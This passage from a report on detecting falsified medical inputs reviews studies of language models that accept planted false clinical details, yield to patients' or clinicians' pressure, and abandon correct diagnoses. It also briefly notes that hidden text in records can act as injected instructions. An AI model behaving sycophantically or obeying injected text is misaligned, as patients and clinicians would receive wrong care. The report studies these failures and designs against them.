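The actual figure was 40.2%, or 0.81 times the prediction. All three combinations that included fabrication fell short of their predictions (ratios of 0.70 to 0.81), while the three without it came out about as predicted (0.97 to 1.09). This matters in practice because people who lie for gain usually have something to hide as well. For example, a patient who falsely claims to have lost a bottle of opioids is unlikely to mention a second doctor who prescribes them.

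### What the benchmark cannot settle

Luo and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to play every patient because it carried out all nine scripted behaviours in a trial, while GPT-5.1 managed two. This keeps the experiment consistent, but real liars forget what they planned to say, and some lie much better than any script. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares models playing psychiatric patients with real people, including people told to feign illness. The feigners reported about 0.6 more symptoms than matched genuine patients, a difference that could be due to chance, while the models reported 0.7 to 2.8 more. If simulated patients in other tests also exaggerate their symptoms, those tests may give a wrong estimate of the harm a real liar would do.

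The benchmark leaves out examinations and laboratory results, so its scores show how models perform unaided. Luo and colleagues recommend checking patients' accounts against such findings and against health records. Only Gemini used extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. The other four models might have done better with it, although Gemini's large losses are not encouraging.

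For a designer, the benchmark's most serious gap is that it doesn't measure how often a model disbelieves an honest patient. A model that ignored every surprising symptom might do better with fabricators, but it would harm people with rare diseases. Few of those people are likely to be among the 85 cases, since each case was ordinary enough for at least one model to solve from conversation alone. A designer can therefore use the benchmark to show that models believe too much, but not to decide how much more skeptical they should be.

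### Invented details in case notes

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler kind of falsehood in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*. They wrote 300 short case descriptions, each containing one made-up laboratory test, physical or X-ray sign, or disease. After physicians had checked the cases, the researchers gave each one to six models and counted how often a model accepted the made-up detail and elaborated on it.

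In a test of six language models, the models repeated or elaborated on a false detail planted in a clinical case in 50–82% of outputs, depending on the model and the prompt. A prompt designed to reduce such errors lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, from 53% to 23%. Setting the models to give their most predictable answers made no significant difference.

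The group later repeated the test on GPT-5 (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025, *New Model, Old Risks?*). The model accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, a higher rate than GPT-4o's. One cautionary prompt reduced the rate to 7.67%, and GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4o at following such an instruction.

The warning is worth including because it adds only one paragraph of text and removes most of these errors. But each of the 300 original cases contained a made-up detail, so the 2025 figures don't show how the warning affects the handling of true details that merely look strange. A made-up test is also easier to catch than most lies, because no textbook lists it. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such experiments, classes the first Omar study as unlike real-world use because it involves intentional misrepresentation.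 Transplant programmes and renewal services do have to worry about intentional misrepresentation, but anyone trying to deceive them would choose a real test and a believable number.

In February 2026, the group published a larger experiment in The Lancet Digital Health. The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation* reports 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, while Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, reports nine models and more than a million prompts. The researchers inserted one false recommendation into real hospital discharge notes. One altered note advised patients bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk. The researchers also used health myths from Reddit and short cases written by physicians.

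Overall, the models accepted about 32% of the false material, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). They accepted almost 47% of the false recommendations in hospital discharge notes and 9% of the false material in Reddit posts. They made these errors even though the basic prompt asked them to identify incorrect or fabricated information, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*.

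Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, concludes that whether these models accept a claim depends more on how it is written than on whether it is correct. The gap between hospital notes and Reddit is weak evidence for this because the two sets contained different claims. The Reddit set included a claim about the medical use of rectal garlic, which a model could reject however it was written. Prompts that changed only the framing provide better evidence. Models accepted a claim more often when the user posed as a senior clinician who endorsed it, and less often, about one time in eight, when the user appealed to its popularity.

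This finding is a problem for software that reads health records, because a hospital's false entry or an AI scribe's sentence slanted towards a higher bill is written in the kind of prose in which models were least likely to flag false information. Text hidden in a record or an image can also act as an instruction to the model rather than as information about the patient, so designers should treat everything the model reads as potentially hostile.

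### Pressure is different from falsified data

Language models tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang et al., 2026) measured it in simulated emergency departments. One model played a patient who asked for something that guidelines advise against: opioids for a three-day-old back strain, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection, or a CT scan for a migraine. Another model played the doctor and had the relevant guideline in its instructions. The patient kept pressing for ten exchanges with one of five tactics, such as expressing fear, citing a supposed study or refusing to give up.

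Across 19 models and 1,425 encounters, the rate at which models gave in to requests ranged from 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 Mini) to 100% (Mistral Medium 3.1). Opioid requests succeeded least often (27.2%), followed by antibiotics (37.9%) and CT scans (44.0%). GPT-5 refused every request for opioids and antibiotics but ordered the scan in 52% of encounters. Peng and colleagues suspect that models resist more when the harm is vivid, as with addiction, than when it is slow and diffuse, as with radiation. Success rates varied little by tactic, from 35.1% to 39.3%. Two physicians rated 95 of the conversations and agreed almost perfectly with the judging models on whether the doctor had given in.

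The results concern resistance to pressure rather than falsified data, so any reassurance they give the operator of an opioid renewal service may be misplaced. A model under pressure still has the true facts and the right rule, and it fails only if it abandons an answer it could defend. When the facts are falsified, the right rule gives the wrong answer. The sinus patient, for example, has been ill for eight days, and the guideline allows antibiotics once symptoms have lasted ten. If the patient claims eleven, a model that follows the guideline perfectly will prescribe them without any argument from the patient. Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score doesn't show how it would handle that lie. Every request in the experiment was also unjustified, so a model that refused everything would have earned the same score.

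### Patients with wrong beliefs

Patients can also be sincerely wrong, which isn't falsification but can mislead a model in much the same way. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 written cases. After each model had listed its likely diagnoses, a simulated patient insisted on a different one for three turns without reporting any new symptoms. The patient's suggestion was close to the correct diagnosis, an unrelated disease, or a disease that doesn't exist, such as "Avernex syndrome".

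On average, the models, including several small, old ones, adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. Gemma-3-27B accepted invented diseases half the time, while GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 2.8% of conversations and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. When the patient's wrong diagnosis was close to the correct one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%.

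Of the two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 still changed its leading diagnosis in 29.5% of the conversations about a close alternative, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 41.5%. These figures include switches to a third diagnosis. Both models lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on the exam-style cases. Across the nine models, the leading diagnosis changed 65% of the time when the patient disagreed without naming a disease.

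The most persuasive patient in the experiment claimed to have a rare disease and a long history of being dismissed by doctors, but never offered any evidence. Models adopted this patient's belief in 43% of conversations. Training models to discount such patients would be a mistake, because many people with rare diseases do wait years for a diagnosis and would truthfully give the same account. Instead, models need to check what evidence supports the claim.

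### Doctors who argue for the wrong answer

*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested how GPT-4o responds when a supposed clinician gives it a false opinion. GPT-4o first answered 308 exam-style questions, each with five options, and got 216 right. The clinician then told it that it was wrong and named another answer. In some runs the clinician also gave reasons, which GPT-4o itself had written when the researchers asked it to justify each wrong option as if it were correct.

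GPT-4o switched from the right answer to the clinician's wrong one in 1.2% of trials when the clinician gave no reasons, and in 31.2% when the clinician gave invented reasons. The rate rose to 38.7% when the clinician also claimed professional authority. The invented reasons were produced with a single request to a chatbot.

Making the model less likely to change its answers would not solve this, because it would also block valid corrections. When a clinician gave the right answer with valid reasons, GPT-4o corrected 93.5% of the 92 questions it had first answered wrongly. It also accepted invented reasons because it lacked a reliable way to tell good reasons from bad ones.

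Zhu and colleagues reported the experiment with invented reasons only for GPT-4o, an old model, but they also tested group pressure on newer ones. When three physicians unanimously disagreed with a correct answer, without proposing another, GPT-4o abandoned it in 9.7% of cases, Qwen3.7-plus in 28.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 39.8%. Adding one sentence, which stated that current guidelines supported the original answer, cut all three rates to below 1%. None of the models looked the guideline up. The added sentence supported the right answer, but anyone who can write to the model could make the same claim for a wrong one.

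A model's stated confidence does not help identify such errors. In one set of trials, the researchers told GPT-4o that the physician had been right in all nine previous cases. Its confidence then averaged 91.5 out of 100 when its final answer was wrong and 92.0 when that answer was right. A system that passes decisions to a human only when the model reports doubt would miss nearly all of these mistakes.

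Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials on five open-weight models and found that the effect of fake sources depended on when the user raised a false claim. When the claim was in the user's first question, the models endorsed it in 3.08% of trials with several fake sources and 1.99% with none. When the user raised it only after a correct answer, the models endorsed it in 5.67% of trials with fake sources and 8.69% without. The models' written reasoning suggests that they examined a fake source more closely once they had an answer to compare it with.

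These rates are far below those Zhu and colleagues reported, but the two experiments used different models, questions and kinds of evidence. A citation to a fake article is also different from an argument about the patient being treated. Ping and colleagues found that susceptibility varied more between medical questions than between models, so changing the questions could easily shift the overall rate more than using a better model would. Putting the verified answer in the model's instructions helped in both situations. A hospital can do that for medical knowledge, but it has no verified answer about whether a patient's tablets are lost.

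A model that recognises false evidence may still abandon its answer later. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) covers four small models that read medical images. In 915 conversations, a model at first rejected the fabricated evidence and kept its answer, but in 362 of these (40%) it abandoned that answer later in the conversation. A designer who wants to use a model's detection of false evidence should therefore record it when it first appears and not wait for the final answer.

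### Which models these results describe

None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026. The first Omar study and the trials with invented reasons used GPT-4o and other models of its generation. Peng and colleagues ran their encounters in October 2025, and MedDialBench used leading models from early 2026. The newest models tested, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, appear only in the work on false beliefs and, for Claude, the work on persuasion by clinicians.

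Progress has been uneven across model generations. Newer models resist invented diseases much better than older ones. Yet GPT-5 accepted more invented details than GPT-4o until it received a warning, and Claude Sonnet 5 gave way to three imaginary physicians four times as often as GPT-4o did. In the emergency department simulation, GPT-5 Mini gave in five times as often as the older GPT-4.1 Nano. Larger models did better on average in both the 2026 Omar study and the work on false beliefs. The evidence on medical training is mixed. Medically tuned models did worse than general ones according to The Lancet, but Manoranjan and colleagues found that MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, changed its diagnosis much less often than the original. A hospital can't infer how its system will behave from the model's age, size or label, and an update may change that behavior.

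### What a designer may assume

A designer can reasonably assume that a good current model can take a history from a cooperative or muddled patient, and that it can recover some of what a reluctant patient leaves out if it asks about the standard topics every time. An explicit warning will probably help the model catch things that don't exist, but the designer needs to find out how many honest patients the warning leads the model to doubt before relying on it.

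Current models can't be relied on to notice a plausible lie, keep a correct answer when someone argues with them, or sound less certain after someone has misled them. Better models will probably catch more lies that contradict themselves or conflict with medical knowledge. A careful lie does neither, so even a more intelligent model can't distinguish it from a true account.

The transplant and monitoring cases are harder to judge from this research, because none of these experiments gave a model a false value for a real laboratory test or a made-up series of device readings. A model might detect three weeks of identical pulse readings if asked to look for patterns. But a vendor could defeat that check by adding a little random variation, and a false creatinine of 2.9 would already look plausible. Until someone tests these cases, designers should assume that the model will accept both kinds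 of false data, and should check the data against a source that the hospital or vendor can't edit.

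## Checking inputs against sources the interested party does not control

A check compares an input with another source, and how strong the resulting evidence is depends on who controls that source. The cheapest checks use only the patient's existing record, which the interested party may also have written. More expensive checks need another organisation's records or a new test. Software can run the cheap checks on every input and reserve the expensive ones for inputs that fail a cheap check or that the incentive table marks as tempting to falsify. The table in this section lists the checks from cheapest to most expensive.

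| Check | What it compares | Falsehoods it catches | Honest cases it catches by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | Inputs in the same record with each other | A value that conflicts with related ones | Illnesses or drugs that move one value and not the other |
| Physical plausibility | An input with what a body or device can do | Impossible or oddly regular values | Pacemakers, extreme illness, faulty devices |
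| Earlier values | A new result with the patient's last one | Large sudden changes, another patient's blood | Sudden illness, a new treatment |
| Independent source | An input with a record the interested party doesn't control | Invented entries, figures altered in copying | Clerical errors, readings logged at the wrong time |
| Fresh measurement | An input with a new test that someone else carries out | False claims about a lasting condition | Patients who have recovered or got worse since |

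Each check should return "agreement", "discrepancy", or "no comparison possible". The last needs its own label so that a patient with no earlier blood tests, for example, isn't recorded as having passed a comparison with them.

### Checks within the record

Diabetes offers an example of checking internal consistency. HbA1c, a blood marker, reflects average glucose over roughly three months, so a high HbA1c alongside normal glucose results needs an explanation. The review *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)* describes a statistical model that Strylewicz and Doctor built to find such mismatches. They tested it on results from a diabetes trial, after introducing errors into half of the samples from one visit. Given one altered and one intact sample, the model would rate the altered one as more suspect 79% of the time. Laboratory experts managed 73% at best,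 and guessing would give 50%. The check also flags honest patients, such as those whose HbA1c is misleadingly low because they recently lost a lot of blood.

A plausibility check needs only a list of limits. It rejects a pulse of 600 or a scan dated before the patient's birth, and it can flag a pulse that never varies.

### The patient's earlier results

Nosanchuk and Gottman proposed comparing each laboratory result with the patient's previous one in 1974, as a way to find misidentified specimens, according to *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*. Laboratories call this a delta check. The software calculates

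change = (new result − previous result) / previous result × 100%

and holds the new result for review if the change falls outside set limits.

Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), in *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, derived change limits from a year of inpatient results at a Barcelona hospital. They set the limits to exclude the largest 5% of falls and the largest 5% of rises. For creatinine, the limits were −25% and +40%, based on 26,570 pairs of results typically three days apart. The limits were −46% and +101% for bilirubin, a marker of liver function, and ±4% for sodium.

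They then applied the limits to 43 reports that the laboratory already knew were wrong. In 31 of these, fluid from a drip had contaminated the sample, and in 12 the tube had the wrong name on it. The limits for creatinine alone caught 25 of the 43, and those for a set of five tests (potassium, albumin, creatinine, glucose and haemoglobin) caught all of them. Staff had found these errors by their usual methods, so the result doesn't show how many unnoticed errors the limits would find. It also doesn't show how well they would detect falsification, because none of the errors was deliberate.

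Each limit also flags 10% of ordinary pairs by design. If the five tests varied independently, 41% of ordinary samples (1 − 0.9⁵) would exceed at least one limit. Related tests tend to move together, so the real figure is probably lower, but many honest results would still be flagged. Croatian guidance for laboratories, *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, lists natural variation and changes in the patient's condition or treatment, as well as errors, among the causes of a large difference.

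Machine learning can weigh several changes at once. In *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues (2025) used 799,721 blood samples from a German hospital to simulate mix-ups by swapping results between patients on the same ward. With only three values from the blood count, their model scored above 90% on a measure combining the share of swaps caught with the share of alarms that are right. But about half of their pairs were swaps, whereas they cite an estimate of one mix-up in 1,000 samples in practice, where false alarms would make up a far larger share of alarms.

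### What hidden meters and inhaler loggers found

The most direct evidence for using independent sources comes from devices that recorded what patients did while the patients kept their own records. Mazze, Pasmantier and colleagues (1985), in *Self-Monitoring of Capillary Blood Glucose*, gave people with type 1 diabetes glucose meters that contained a memory chip. Thirteen people took part twice, first for two weeks without knowing about the chip and later for six weeks after being told about it. The share of diary entries with no corresponding meter reading was 34% in the first period and 1% in the second. When an entry did have a corresponding reading, the two figures were identical 72% of the time in the first period and 99% in the second.

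Individual results varied widely around the averages. Three of the 13 people invented no diary entries in the first period, while six had no meter reading behind more than half of their entries. One man tested once a day, wrote down a lower figure than the meter showed and added four invented ones. Once he knew about the meter's memory, he tested four times a day, and the readings showed episodes of low blood sugar that had been missing from his diary. A doctor or a program adjusting his insulin from the diary could have made these episodes worse. He had no obvious financial motive, which fits the survey finding that patients often hide things to avoid a lecture.

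Patients' knowledge that the meter stored their readings may not explain all of the improvement in their diaries, since in the second period they also saw printouts of their readings at clinic visits. Keeping honest diaries didn't significantly improve their blood sugar.

In a later study, *Reliability of self-monitoring of blood glucose by CSII-treated patients* (1989), 14 people with insulin pumps used glucose meters for 21 days without knowing that the meters stored their readings. About 19% of their diary entries had no matching meter reading, and they left out 12% of real readings. Yet average glucose was almost the same in the diaries (8.23 mmol/L) as in the meters (8.49 mmol/L), because the diaries mostly smoothed out the swings. Software that compared only averages would therefore have accepted the diaries as accurate.

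A mismatch between a patient's diary and glucose meter is much weaker evidence of invention than these figures might suggest. *Feasibility and effectiveness of self-monitoring of blood glucose among insulin-dependent patients*, a trial in rural Rwanda, found that only 55.3% of diary readings matched the meter on date, time and value. The researchers allowed times to differ by up to an hour, so a patient who filled in the diary from memory each evening could fail without inventing anything. *The influence of demographic, social-educational determinants and diabetes management* found that the diary and meter disagreed for 112 of 153 patients, although the clinic had told patients to bring both.

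Inhaler studies found more deliberate deception. In a US trial of smokers with early lung disease, researchers fitted inhalers with a device that logged the time of every puff, but did not tell 101 participants what it did. At least once during the first year, 30 of these people fired their inhalers more than 100 times within three hours, usually just before a clinic visit, according to *Unpredictability of deception in compliance with physician-prescribed bronchodilator inhaler use* (2000). One of 135 others who knew about the logging did the same.

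The clinic usually checked by weighing the canisters, but the weights and self-reports were similar for people who had emptied their canisters and people who hadn't. The log of puffs did separate the two groups. The researchers also looked for warning signs in age, smoking, symptoms, lung tests and medical history, and found none that predicted who would empty a canister. Designers should therefore be sceptical of software that scores patients by how likely their type is to lie.

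Telling people about a device can also change what they do. Nides, Tashkin and colleagues (1993), in *Improving Inhaler Adherence in a Clinical Trial*, followed 251 participants from the same kind of programme and showed some of them their own logs. After four months, those shown their logs averaged 1.95 inhaler uses a day, against 1.65 in the control group, though doctors had prescribed three. There is a strong case for announcing checks because, in the terms of the earlier inequality, an announced check raises the chance of detection that a person expects and so prevents some falsification. A concealed check only finds falsification afterwards, and patients may resent the secrecy.

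Of 83 inhaler loggers that people with asthma used for about seven months, 44 malfunctioned. A gap in a log can therefore result from a missed dose or a flat battery.

### Measuring again

A fresh measurement takes staff time and may require another needle. It is independent only if someone outside the interested party takes the sample and runs the test. Urine drug tests also need checks on the specimen itself. A new sample shows the patient's condition now, which may differ from their condition when the original sample was taken. Laboratories often keep leftover blood for some days, and retesting the original tube comes closer to checking the original figure. Neither method can check a false story about lost tablets, because there is nothing to measure.

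### Looking at many records together

Some fabrication is invisible in one patient's data but shows up across hundreds of patients. Sponsors of clinical trials face this problem because they rarely see measurements being taken at distant hospitals. Statisticians compare each centre with the others, looking at the average and spread of its values, their last digits, the number of missing visits and any repeated blocks of data. People who invent numbers tend to vary them too little or favour certain digits.

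*Are these data real?* (Al-Marzouki et al., 2005) compared a diet trial that had aroused suspicion with a drug trial that hadn't. Random allocation should make the groups in a trial similar before treatment begins. In the diet trial, the groups' initial measurements differed in their spread and in the pattern of their final digits by more than chance could plausibly explain.

Carlisle (2021), an anaesthetist and journal editor, examined 526 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* and judged that 73 (14%) contained false data. He found false data in 67 of the 153 trials (44%) for which he had a spreadsheet of individual patients, and in 6 of the 373 (2%) for which he had only summary figures. The journal did not request spreadsheets at random, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of having them, and the verdicts were one expert's judgement. But copied rows can't show up in a table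 of averages, so a clinic that buys monitoring should insist on receiving every raw reading with its time, even if its doctors only look at weekly averages.

These methods give evidence about a hospital or vendor, but usually don't identify which patients' records are false. They also flag honest organisations and staff whose data differ from others', such as a centre that treats unusually sick people or a nurse who rounds every blood pressure to the nearest ten.

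### Why looking harder at images doesn't work

Images are the hardest inputs to check. An altered scan has no single value that could be out of range, and an unaltered scan may differ from the previous one because the disease has changed. Hospitals rely on radiologists to notice something odd.

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested whether three radiologists would be fooled by software that adds signs of lung cancer to CT scans or removes them. Of the 80 scans, 30 had an added cancer, 30 had a real one removed and 20 were untouched. Before they knew about the tampering, the radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and found none in 94% of those whose tumours had been removed. After the researchers explained the attack and supplied 20 more scans, the radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the additions and 87% of the removals. An AI screening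 program did no better than the radiologists had in the first test.

Suspicion can also lead radiologists to reject genuine scans, and checking takes time. In a separate test with cruder forgeries, one of these radiologists identified all ten forgeries but also rejected three of the ten genuine scans, and took about two hours to review the 20.

A Pittsburgh team ran a similar experiment on mammograms, reported in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021). The team took 363 cases that an AI model had classified correctly and altered the images to add or remove signs of cancer. The model then got 69.1% of them wrong, missing 42 of the 44 cancers that had been erased and reporting cancer in 209 of the 319 healthy cases where it had been added. Five breast radiologists, asked only whether each image was real, spotted between 29% and 71%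 of the fakes. After the team trained them on 100 pairs of real and altered images, two of the five became significantly worse at recognising genuine mammograms.

General-purpose AI can now produce whole X-rays from a written request. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study in which 17 radiologists from six countries viewed 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. Before they were told that some images were synthetic, 41% of the radiologists noticed ChatGPT's fakes when asked whether anything seemed unusual. Once they knew, they classified 75% of images correctly on average, where guessing would score 50%. Years of experience made no difference. Four AI models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 57% and 85%.

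The results were worse with newer image generators. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, showed four radiologists 1,280 synthetic chest X-rays mixed with 320 real ones. The radiologists caught 45% of the fakes and wrongly doubted 7.6% of the real X-rays. When the researchers placed some of the missed fakes beside a real X-ray of the same disease, the radiologists picked out the fake 79–84% of the time, depending on which model had made it. This suggests that visible traces remain, but a hospital with one doubtful X-ray normally has no matching real one to compare it with.

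These experiments used different images and forgers, so the percentages don't form a trend. In every experiment, inspection missed many fakes and cast doubt on some honest patients.

### Provenance and digital signatures

A digital signature provides a better check than the image's appearance because it can show whether the file has changed since the scanner made it. The scanner's software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if even one pixel does. It combines the hash with a secret key stored in the machine and attaches the result to the file as a signature. The hospital verifies the signature with a matching public key, which can't be used to create signatures. If anyone edits the scan after signing, verification fails, however convincing the edit is. The check takes a fraction of a second and doesn't require a radiologist.

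Signatures are one part of a wider provenance record. For a blood test, this might show that the analyser reported a creatinine of 0.9 at 08:14, that the laboratory system received 0.9 a minute later, and that a named coordinator entered 2.9 in the allocation database at 11:02. The record doesn't show why the figure changed, but it shows which entry to investigate. A copy needs to be kept where the coordinator's department can't alter it.

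Files that no one has falsified can also fail verification. Hospitals compress scans, convert them to other formats and remove names for research, all of which change the file. Certificates, which link a public key to a particular machine, also expire. When a signature fails, the system should therefore flag that the file has changed since signing, and the next step is to fetch the original from the scanner or its archive.

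Few hospitals seem to use signatures for scans. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, supports them, and some suppliers offer the feature. But as of 2019, Mirsky and colleagues had never seen it in use in a hospital's image archive, and one supplier with more than 2,000 installations told them that its hospitals didn't even encrypt scans crossing the network. In 2026, Wang and colleagues were still recommending signatures, as was the team behind the study that RSNA describes. This suggests that signatures haven't become routine, though neither group counted how many hospitals have them.

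Basic provenance is further along. The standard US data set for exchanging health records includes which organisation wrote an entry and when, but not a signature. Signatures can work at scale when regulators require them, as US regulators do for electronic prescriptions of controlled drugs such as opioids.

As long as most genuine scans are unsigned, a missing signature is no reason for suspicion, and software should treat it as "no comparison possible". It becomes informative only once a hospital knows that a particular scanner signs every scan.

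A valid signature shows that a certain machine signed a file and that the file hasn't changed since. The signature will still be valid if the wrong person was in the scanner or the data was already false when the machine signed it. It also can't show that a hospital sent its only scan rather than the worst of six, although numbering the scans in order would reveal gaps. And it is an independent check only if whoever holds the secret key is independent of the interested party.

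### The transplant candidate

Suppose the candidate's creatinine was 0.9 mg/dL last week and the hospital now reports 2.9. The software first checks related results. Urea normally rises with creatinine when kidneys fail, so an unchanged urea would be a discrepancy. But a failing liver makes less urea, so in these patients urea can stay unchanged even when the reported creatinine is accurate.

Plausibility doesn't settle the matter either, because creatinine rises by roughly 1 to 1.5 mg/dL a day with no kidney function, so a rise of 2.0 in a week is possible. A delta check does flag the rise, which is +222% against the Barcelona limit of +40%. But sudden kidney failure is a common complication of severe liver disease, so the check would also flag the patients who most need a liver soon. It would miss the milder exaggeration from the earlier table, because 2.9 is only 21% above the true value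 of 2.4.

Comparing the entry with the laboratory's own file works better. If the analyser reported 0.9 or 2.4, the entry is wrong by a known amount, whether someone falsified or mistyped it. The simplest method is for the laboratory to send signed results straight to the allocation database, so that nobody retypes them. The German staff who entered manipulated values by hand would then have had no field to type in. Software can also compare the ticked dialysis box with the dialysis unit's log or the insurer's bills, but bills can arrive weeks late, so a missing one isn't a discrepancy at first.

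If there is reason to doubt the whole department, someone from outside needs to confirm the patient's identity, draw blood and send the sample to another laboratory. A result of 2.8 would support the hospital. A result of 1.0 two days later would be harder to interpret, because kidneys sometimes recover quickly with fluids. An outside laboratory should therefore retest the original tube if it still exists.

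### The pulse that never changes

The monitoring vendor's cuff has reported a resting pulse of exactly 60 on 21 mornings in a row. A delta check passes every reading because the change from the day before is always zero. The clinic needs a rule that flags too little variation as well as too much.

Such a rule will catch people with pacemakers, so the software should check the record for one before raising a flag. It can also check the blood pressure from the same readings, which varies from day to day even with a pacemaker. If the blood pressure is also identical on all 21 mornings, a pacemaker can't explain it, but a device that keeps resending its last stored value can.

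The easiest independent source to check is the patient, who gains nothing from the daily fee. The clinic can ask patients which mornings they used the cuff, though few will remember three weeks accurately, and those who feel guilty about skipping days may overstate their use. A log on the patient's phone would be better, provided the vendor doesn't run the app.

The clinic can also examine the vendor's patients as a group. In the earlier example, each of 500 patients forgets the cuff five days a month, which should leave about 2,500 gaps. One patient might have a month with no gaps, but if all 500 did, that would be hard to explain without a fault or fabrication. The clinic can check whether five days is a fair expectation by comparing the gaps in another vendor's data.

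Signatures help here only if the vendor doesn't hold the key. If the cuff's manufacturer is a separate company, it could build a key into each cuff so that the device signs every reading along with its time and a running number. The clinic could then detect readings that never came from a cuff, and could tell from gaps in the numbering whether the vendor had dropped any. The clinic still wouldn't know whose arm was in the cuff. To check that, a nurse has to take the patient's pulse at the next visit, or the clinic has to lend the patient its own cuff for a week.

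## Estimating how likely it is that an input was falsified

A discrepancy shows that something is wrong or unusual, but not how likely it is that the input was falsified. That probability depends on how common falsification is where the software runs, and on the check's *sensitivity* (the share of falsified inputs it flags) and *specificity* (the share of unfalsified inputs it passes).

Suppose a renewal service receives 10,000 requests, of which 2% contain falsified data. A check with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 160 of the 200 falsified requests and 490 of the 9,800 honest ones. Only 160 of the 650 flags are correct, so the positive predictive value is about 25%, and about three out of four flagged patients have told the truth.

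At a base rate of 30%, the same check produces 2,400 true flags and 350 false ones, so about 87% of flags are correct. US neuropsychologists reported a similar rate of probable exaggeration in injury and disability claims. Most flags could therefore be correct in a disability office, even if most flags from the same software are wrong in an ordinary clinic.

Bayes' rule gives the same answers in one step. It uses the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more often a flag appears on a falsified input than on an honest one:

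likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.80 / 0.05 = 16

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

At a 2% base rate, the odds of falsification start at 2 to 98. Multiplying by 16 makes them 32 to 98, which is a probability of 32 / (32 + 98), or about 25%.

A request that passes the check is less likely to have been falsified. At the 2% base rate, 40 of the 9,350 requests that pass are falsified, or 0.4%. At the 30% base rate, the figure is 8%.

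### When a second check helps

Suppose the service runs a second, equally accurate check on the 650 flagged requests. If the two checks are independent, the second flags 128 of the 160 falsified requests and about 25 of the 490 honest ones, so about 84% of the requests flagged twice are falsified. Independence here means that an honest request flagged by the first check is no more likely than any other honest request to be flagged by the second, and that the same holds among falsified requests. If the second check repeats the first, it flags the same 650 requests and the falsified share stays at 25%.

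| Base rate | One flag | Two flags, independent checks | Two flags, second check repeats the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7% | 56% | 7% |
| 2% | 25% | 84% | 25% |
| 10% | 64% | 97% | 64% |
| 30% | 87% | 99% | 87% |

Most real pairs of checks fall in between. If the second check flags 90% of the falsified requests that failed the first and 40% of the honest requests that failed it, then 42% of the requests flagged by both are falsified.

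In the transplant case, a patient with a failing liver whose kidneys then fail can trigger both the delta check on creatinine and the comparison of creatinine with urea, so the second flag adds little to the first. A comparison with the laboratory's own file raises false alarms for other reasons, such as typing errors, so its flag adds much more. Two language models given the same patient's story probably add little to each other, since both may flag a strange but true account. Designers can measure the overlap between two checks by running both on inputs they know were not falsified and counting how often both flag the same input.

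However, requiring two flags misses 72 of the 200 falsified requests. Acting on either flag catches 192 of them, but it also flags 956 requests from honest patients, and the share of flagged requests that are falsified drops to 17%.

### Epic's opioid risk score

Some scores that hospitals already use have this problem. Epic, a large US maker of health record software, offers one that estimates a patient's risk of opioid abuse or overdose. Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026), in *External Validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model*, tested it on 704,764 primary care patients in three health systems who had no diagnosis of opioid use disorder (addiction to opioids) at the start. The researchers then checked which patients received that diagnosis or overdosed within 12 months.

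The score separated patients well, with a c-statistic of 0.815. This means that a patient who had the outcome scored higher than one who didn't about 81.5% of the time. But only about 7% of the patients it rated high risk had the outcome (185 of roughly 2,665), and it missed 2,177 of the 2,362 people who did.

The high-risk label has a likelihood ratio of about 22, higher than the invented check's 16. It is still wrong for 93% of the patients who receive it because only 0.3% of patients had the outcome. The c-statistic doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on the base rate. Hooker and colleagues advise health systems to test such models on their own patients before using them.

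### NarxCare's 75%

NarxCare, made by the US company Bamboo Health, summarises state records of prescriptions for controlled drugs and calculates an overdose risk score from 0 to 999. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) lists a precision (positive predictive value) of 75%, a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 81%.

Those three figures can all be correct only if half of the cases in the calculation were people who had died of an overdose. In the company's training data, such people made up about 1% of cases, and at that rate the same sensitivity and specificity give a precision of 3%. Even among patients who scored 800 or more, 32 had died of an overdose and 192 had not.

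In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild the score from its published description, using California's prescription records and a national insurance claims database. Precision ranged from 0.01 to 0.32, far below 0.75, even after they added social and economic data and tried more complex models. They suggest that the company may have used undisclosed inputs or processing steps, or that information about the outcome may have leaked into its training data.

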